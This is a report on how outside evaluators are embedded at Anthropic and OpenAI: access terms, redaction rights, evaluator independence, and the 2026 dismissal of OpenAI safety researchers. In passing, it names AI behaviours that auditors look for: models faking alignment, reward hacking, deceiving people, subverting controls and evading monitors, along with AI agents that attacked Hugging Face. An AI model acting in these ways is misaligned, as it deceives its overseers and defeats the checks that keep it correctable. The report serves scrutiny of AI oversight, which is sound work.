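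Giving developers time to fix a fault before it is published is normal in computer security, but without a deadline, a developer that is slow to fix the fault can delay the report. Agreeing on the scope beforehand also gives an evaluator less freedom than an employee, who can usually follow a problem from one team to the next. METR's investigators could not do this in the Hugging Face case.

### The argument over who controls the report

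Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Both sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether either had a stake in the outcome.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models work and both sides got used to working together.

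A right to approve reports is editorial control in the ordinary sense, so Anthropic's practice with new auditors is hard to reconcile with what Amodei wrote in September. Anthropic reasonably worries that a firm new to its systems will misread what it finds, but the company could deal with most such errors by commenting on a draft, without a veto.

OpenAI told Reuters that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. In the summer pilot, however, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

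Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common when technology companies hire outside firms. But nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so a developer with this clause could remove most of the evidence from the report without changing its conclusions.

CNA reports that METR made its own proposals on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The public summary of METR's work in the OpenAI pilot was still unpublished at the time.

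### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It is building a three-tier system in which an evaluator's tier determines how much it sees and whether it needs permission to publish.

Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

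In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public. Press accounts of the announcement do not name any evaluators in this tier.

The third tier combines employee-level access with similar publication rights, and only METR has reached it. Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with less access and weaker publication rights. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is planning model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended with Anthropic. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face.

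According to Infobae's summary, Anthropic set out four conditions for a useful evaluator. The evaluator needs the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model was only pretending to be aligned. It also needs financial and operational independence, enough access to learn how the developer trained its models and how the safeguards work, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio does not yet have that freedom to publish.

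Starting with narrow projects is sensible because a developer can learn whether an outside team handles secrets carefully before showing it more. But Anthropic also decides which evaluators move to a higher tier, so a first-tier evaluator that wants more access has a reason to avoid annoying the company. If it softens its criticisms, readers of its report will not see the original versions.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

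The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic also encourages employees to do so.

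This instruction should remove much of an engineer's doubt about what they may share. They can assume sharing is permitted unless the question involves customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

The exception for architecture could stop METR from finding out why a behaviour arose if the cause lies in how Anthropic built the model.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they covered. This goes further than the redaction summary statement in the Hugging Face report, because METR can also publicly disagree with the company's reasons.

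How much Anthropic can remove from a report depends on which categories of information it may redact. UA.News lists customer data, privileged material and architecture, which METR's team is not supposed to see anyway. If those were the only categories, Anthropic would rarely have anything to redact. But Anthropic has also said that some details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive, so the full list may be longer.

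The arrangement restricts METR as an organisation too. The six researchers work under enforceable agreements, and the rest of METR's staff cannot share in the work, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This also addresses the fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, and it restricts METR less than a ban on working for two developers at once. But it means a METR researcher at Anthropic who sees something odd cannot simply ask a METR colleague working at OpenAI whether it happens there.

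Anthropic compared the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The day-to-day work may well be similar, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank cannot remove them.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's announcement. When Reuters reported the terms, it had not received a response from METR. How well the terms work will be clearer once the team publishes an assessment that Anthropic dislikes.

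### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI calls these organisations "embedded assessors". Each has a separate task, and the terms of their agreements differ a good deal.

Apollo has the widest task on paper. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its researchers will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, which here means attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length, turns this into four claims for Apollo to assess:

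1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors had flagged. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also lists relevant code and the results of training runs, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. Apollo could use these to check whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people, which it could not learn by questioning the finished model.

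Apollo can examine only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable record from a training run will usually also contain intellectual property.

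Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors can detect subversion. Both will list questions that Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this right to describe the conditions of its own work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

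METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In this kind of training, a model is rewarded for doing well on tasks, and it may learn to cheat if cheating earns rewards. METR will use checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two also agreed in principle on a second test of OpenAI's monitoring, wider than the summer pilot, without settling its scope.

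Transluce will study OpenAI's own alignment tests and judge whether they are good enough to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developer wanted. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of terms at either company. The six-week pilot starts in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use).

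Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. METR's earlier log of the Hugging Face investigation was an informative record of this kind. Transluce takes complaints about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If this fails, Transluce can also go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

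Transluce controls the text of its public report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about internal-only models.

The second restriction could hide the most important findings. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model. If Transluce learned that OpenAI's tests had missed a similar problem in an internal-only model, the board's committee would read about it but the public would not. OpenAI has accepted more openness than this before, when it allowed METR to publish detailed findings about the model behind the attack.

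Goodfire's task is the least like an audit. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to analyse what happens inside models during training, and help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. This work may make models safer, but thezvi thinks it looks much like a contractor's job, and outsiders cannot learn whether OpenAI's safety claims are true from a report written mainly to help engineers fix a model.

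### Talking to OpenAI's staff

Apollo can interview employees whom OpenAI has authorised. It can suggest names, but OpenAI selects them. If someone else approaches the team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report.

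Because OpenAI chooses the candidates, Apollo cannot treat them as a random sample of staff. Under the rule about unapproved staff, employees who come forward without being on the list, the ones an auditor would most like to hear from, would have to accept that OpenAI will know about the conversation before it properly begins. METR had asked for private interviews 33 days earlier, and the Apollo agreement nearly rules out such interviews for these employees.

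OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not yet on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about what assessors have learned informally. The process matters because, under another of its terms, Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues once switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing training. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's records, it has independent proof and can report the gap. If the records no longer exist, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

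A good argument for requiring confirmation is that the engineer may have misremembered or may be repeating a rumour. A careful auditor would want a second source anyway. Apollo's right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI some reason to answer.

However, if nobody wrote a fact down, there may be no independent proof of it, so OpenAI effectively decides whether the public can learn it. Readers who hear that OpenAI declined an attestation will not know whether the engineer's account was false, confidential or embarrassing. Asking for an attestation may also expose the engineer, because OpenAI then learns that somebody has talked. If only three of the approved employees worked on that monitor, it can probably guess who.

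The other agreements are less clear on this point. OpenAI has promised Transluce access to researchers who can provide context. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

Slack messages would show an evaluator what staff said before they knew anyone outside the company would ask about it, as internal chats did in the Boeing case. But the messages also contain jokes, private matters and half-formed worries, and staff might write less frankly if they knew outsiders were reading. A developer could reduce that problem by letting evaluators search only the channels relevant to their questions.

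### The two programmes compared

The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic, the most open of that company's tiers, with all four agreements at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unknown | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027. METR and Goodfire: unknown |
| Access to staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague, outside three excluded categories | Apollo: employees OpenAI has authorised. Transluce: researchers who can provide context. METR and Goodfire: unknown |
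| Internal messages | Unknown, though METR has tools on a par with those of risk staff | No access to Slack, according to Von Arx |
| Who sets the scope | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices; who chooses the specific questions is unknown | OpenAI and each evaluator agree on it in advance; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance; METR may publicly dispute the company's reasons | Confidential information, including intellectual property; Apollo and Transluce may explain the effect on their conclusions |
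| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Evaluators can publish after redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

METR has better terms at Anthropic than any of the four evaluators is known to have at OpenAI. But SecureBio, in Anthropic's first tier, needs the company's approval to publish, whereas Transluce, at OpenAI, controls its own report. Anthropic has given METR exceptional access and kept tighter control over others, so describing only METR's terms would make Anthropic's programme look more open than it is.

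The evidence about the two companies also comes from different sources. So much is known about the weaknesses of OpenAI's agreements because Apollo and Transluce published the limits on their own work. The public knows METR's terms at Anthropic mainly from Anthropic, and some of the terms marked "unknown" could be as restrictive as OpenAI's.

### Does OpenAI's programme meet Altman's pledge?

METR proposed a useful standard in October for experiments on unreleased models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". The objection that no employee sees everything doesn't apply, because the standard refers to employees doing similar work. An evaluator who studies training incentives would get the same access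 as OpenAI's own researchers on that topic, and would not need payroll records.

The agreements don't meet that standard. OpenAI's researchers can presumably use Slack and talk to one another without a list of approved colleagues. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Since Transluce agreed to the terms and intends to return in 2027, it had little reason to exaggerate their faults. The assignments are also short, and thezvi points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

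Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed reached the same conclusion. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Both men knew the negotiations or the work at first hand, but were in dispute with their former employer. Mother Jones also has a dispute with OpenAI, which its parent organisation is suing.

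OpenAI has not claimed that the programme gives auditors employee-like access. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and had chosen those that matter most for assessing key safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on safety measures.

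These arguments explain why a first phase might be limited, and a careful developer could reasonably test its procedures on small projects, but they don't show that the first phase meets the pledge. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI still intends to meet it. The planned return of Transluce, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions, is some evidence that it does. However, OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise when it announced the programme, which is evidence against this.

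### The December dispute over Apollo's scope

Within three weeks, Apollo publicly disputed what its agreement allowed. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

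Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's statement a mischaracterisation. Elbadil's Arabic-language report, *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), adds that a technical employee at OpenAI replied that the "part" was the full training run of a frontier model called GPT-Next. Both accounts are brief and second-hand, and neither shows what the two sides had agreed.

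Meinke and the OpenAI employee could both be right about the facts. A full training run of a leading model is a large body of evidence, but it covers only one stage in the life of one model. Apollo could use it to study the first claim on its list, that training did not reward subversion, at least for that model. The third claim is about what models did when OpenAI's staff used them, so Apollo would need records from that use to say much about it.

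The right to meta-transparency let Apollo tell the public before its final report that it considered the scope too narrow. OpenAI therefore had to answer while there were still months left to change the scope. In early December, it was unclear whether OpenAI would widen it.

### Who pays evaluators, and what else they depend on

Developers choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to check people who will see unreleased models, but a developer could use the same power to reject a researcher known for harsh reports and cite confidentiality as the reason.

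In September, evaluators published a letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Reuters reports that the signatories want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. Tom's Guide describes what appears to be the same letter from evaluators, in which they argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

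Anthropic's choice of Accenture conflicts with that last condition. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A damaging report by Faculty could therefore hurt a business that earns money for its parent company, Accenture, even if Anthropic never mentions the connection.

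Financial auditors have struggled with the same conflict. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to public companies whose accounts they audit. AI evaluation has no such rule, and few firms can supply as many staff as Accenture. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust what they report. To earn that trust, Faculty would have to publish its terms and show that it can criticise Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the appointment, the two companies had not yet settled how Faculty would report its findings.

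The nonprofits have fewer financial ties. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to models. Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own funds. Working without payment from developers removes the incentive to please a paying client, but limits the work to what donors will support.

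OpenAI once considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi relays. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that OpenAI might want to buy has more to lose from a hostile report than a nonprofit does. Apollo's connection to OpenAI is professional rather than commercial. It has worked with OpenAI to test methods for training models not to scheme, so it understands the subject well, but it may now have to judge methods it helped study.

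Even unpaid evaluators depend on the developer for future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR admitted to a similar pressure in its Hugging Face report. Developers can also influence what evaluators publish in milder ways. For METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final wording.

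Longer agreements and several evaluators at each company would weaken this dependence. A developer that can end an arrangement after six weeks has more influence over the report than one that has committed to two years. An evaluator is also less likely to leave out a serious problem if another evaluator at the same developer may report it.

### Google, Meta and xAI

These three developers all signed the White House accord in September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Independent evaluation is one of the accord's four safety measures, but the one-page text does not specify how the evaluations should work. A signatory could comply through either a few days of black-box testing or a permanent team on site.

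Less is known about what the three offer beyond this. xAI has given METR access to models for evaluations, and Google has allowed several kinds of outside testing, including the encrypted trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Neither arrangement is known to have included interviews with staff, access to internal documents or a workplace inside the company. The accord is Meta's only commitment on record to outside review comparable with what Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September.

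## What happens to employees who talk to auditors?

Employees who answer auditors' questions usually aren't parties to the access agreements between developers and auditors, and an employer that dislikes an answer may dismiss them. In the most prominent case, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI and the researchers still disagree about the reason.

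### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's inquiry into the attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three wanted developers to keep building models whose chains of thought people can read. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on the subject before they joined OpenAI, and Wang co-authored it.

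The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the months before the dismissals. Over the summer, people at several AI companies discussed new kinds of model that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking developers not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

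By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy with the company's secrets removed.

Greenblatt was also helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak was in regular contact with him. They used OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access.

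On 1 September, six days after METR's report came out, The Information published an article about a technique that reportedly made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

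The dismissals became public on 1 October. A week later, the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and each posted a separate account. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October.

### What each side says

Neither side disputes that Korbak was METR's contact, that the researchers used Signal, or that OpenAI dismissed them after an internal investigation. The two sides disagree about what the researchers did wrong and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. The table draws on The Wall Street Journal's reporting and on the researchers' posts, as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

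| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels; nothing in writing and no details | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason |
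| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any | None on what he shared |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had the access from earlier recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

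All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company or being the source of the article about Astra. Balesni says the company's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They denied that the researchers' safety concerns had played any part in the firings, and wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would keep forgiving good-faith mistakes. Korbak and Balesni believe their safety work was the real reason.

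OpenAI's comments leave it unclear whether contact with METR was part of the case against the researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The word "beyond" suggests that the mishandling included that work. OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox, but it may have objected to something she did with it.

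The public does not know what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, who received it, which written rule they allegedly broke, or whether all three are accused of the same thing. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. A company might also stay silent because an explanation would weaken its position in a lawsuit or reveal the secret it wanted to protect. But OpenAI's silence means outsiders cannot check the claim of a further breach. The researchers' accounts are more specific, but the researchers are defending their reputations and can't answer an accusation that nobody has spelled out.

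### The letter's recommendations

The three researchers did not ask for their jobs back in the recommendations that ended their letter. As thezvi quotes them, they asked OpenAI to do three things:

1. Keep its September commitment to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning those partnerships.
2. Preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models.
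3. Go on supporting open dialogue between its safety researchers and outside ones.

They also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Balesni's job included work with other companies on keeping models monitorable, according to Associated Press (2026).

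An unnamed research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. As thezvi pointed out, agreeing was easy for OpenAI because it was unlikely to publicly oppose openness or its own public promises.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four organisations it signed agreements with in November, but those agreements fall well short of the access Altman had promised. The dismissals may not have caused the restrictions, because OpenAI's managers were already trying in the summer to limit what METR saw.

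### The risk of being the contact person

Whichever side is right in this case, a developer cannot list in advance every fact an auditor may ask about, so the contact person has to decide many times a day whether an answer gives away too much. If the rule is unclear, that person finds out where the limit is only when the company objects.

Suppose METR asks why a set of transcripts ends abruptly, and the contact person knows that the answer involves how OpenAI resets its agents' working environments during training. Saying "the environment reset" is probably harmless, but explaining how often and why might reveal a training method. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI redacted details of how often the environments reset. The company could remove those details from a draft before publication, but it could not take back what an employee had already told an investigator in conversation.

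Employees also risk their jobs only by saying too much. If they say too little, the auditor may reach a weaker conclusion, and nobody may ever notice why.

An auditor might ask 100 questions, of which 90 are plainly harmless and 10 are doubtful. If each doubtful answer has an independent 10% chance of drawing a later objection from the company, a contact person who answers everything has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of drawing at least one. Someone who declines all the doubtful questions avoids that risk and still looks cooperative, having answered 90% of the questions. But the declined questions are likely to include the most important ones, since trade secrets and evidence about risk often overlap.

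The choice of messaging channel creates a similar problem. Automatic deletion, which Korbak calls standard practice in Silicon Valley, protects secrets if someone steals a phone, but it also removes the evidence of what a contact person said. If the relevant messages are gone, neither Korbak nor OpenAI can use them to show whether he kept the company's secrets. US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion since 2021 for failing to keep required records of business that staff discussed on personal messaging apps. An approved channel that stores messages would protect a careful employee as well as the company.

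A company has some reason to keep its rules flexible. A detailed list of forbidden subjects would show rivals where the secrets are, and a clever leaker could share secrets the list didn't quite cover. But a flexible rule lets a company tolerate a practice for months and then treat it as misconduct. The researchers say that OpenAI did this, while OpenAI says its policies were clear. If OpenAI published the relevant policy, outsiders could better judge these claims, even without details of the three cases.

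### Are other staff now afraid to talk?

The researchers claim that their dismissal has had a chilling effect, meaning that staff keep silent for fear of punishment, even when no rule forbids them to speak. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that people at OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three researchers.

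This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, but it would be wrong to dismiss it, because they are also the people a frightened colleague would be most likely to confide in. There is little independent support for it. In October, thezvi noticed that nobody still at OpenAI had commented publicly on the dismissals. Fear would explain that, but so would legal advice, respect for colleagues' privacy, or trust in the company's account. Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry criticised the dismissals publicly, but both had already left OpenAI.

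OpenAI replied, without giving figures, that its staff debate safety every day, often very critically, and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. METR, which would notice early if OpenAI's staff became more guarded, declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

There is at least a record of how freely people spoke before. While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote publicly that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad he was allowed to say so. Wang counted 1,385 signatures besides her own on a petition for the US government to slow AI development, and guessed that the signatories were 8–10% of staff at the leading developers.

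If far fewer OpenAI employees sign the next such petition under their own names, that would be some evidence of a chilling effect. Auditors could also count how many employees agree to be interviewed and how many volunteer information, as several did when METR was investigating the Hugging Face attack. But these counts will be hard to interpret at OpenAI, because the company introduced new restrictions on conversations with auditors soon after the dismissals.

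Those restrictions are the closest thing to the rules the researchers requested. OpenAI's protocols, published on 16 November, include a section on discussions with employees and attestation. Employees whom OpenAI has authorised to talk to Apollo at least know they are allowed to. But Apollo must tell OpenAI about anyone else who approaches it, so other employees now have a clearer reason to stay silent.

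OpenAI does not appear to have published a general rule for contact outside the programme. An employee who wants to discuss a policy proposal with a researcher at another organisation, as Balesni did, may still have to guess whether this is allowed. The three dismissed researchers also objected to the November terms. According to thezvi, they argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

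### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit from California

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

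The lawmakers' letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI left these warnings out of its reply to a previous letter from Casar, dated 31 August.

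If that account is right, the employees raised their worry internally, as companies usually prefer, and it didn't work. Other staff might conclude that they should take such a worry to an auditor instead, which makes it more important to know what happens to people who do.

The lawmakers were in the House minority and could not force OpenAI to answer. No reply from the company appears to have become public, and there is no public sign that any of the three researchers has sued.

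California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which are not designed to protect employees from retaliation. The state might still obtain documents or testimony that help explain the dismissals, if the court considers them relevant.

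### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

Many people doubted OpenAI's explanation because the company had been in similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team working on controlling future AI systems, for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his side on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation during the crisis of November 2023, and had written a memo criticising the company's security. He also said that the alleged leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for highly capable AI by 2027 or 2028.

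OpenAI later said that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his dismissal. As in the 2026 dismissals, an employee thought he had removed the secrets from a document, and the company disagreed. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him which document was the problem, whereas the researchers dismissed in 2026 say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

A month after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth far more than their salary.

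Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024) reports that the company then announced it would remove the ban on criticism and the threat to equity from its exit agreements, and admitted the terms were inappropriate. It also told former employees that it would not enforce most of the bans they had already signed. This made it easier for people to speak after leaving, but current employees can still lose their jobs for it.

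In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. One of its requests relates to auditing. The signatories wanted companies to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators, and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise. A body such as METR could fill the last role. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

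Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

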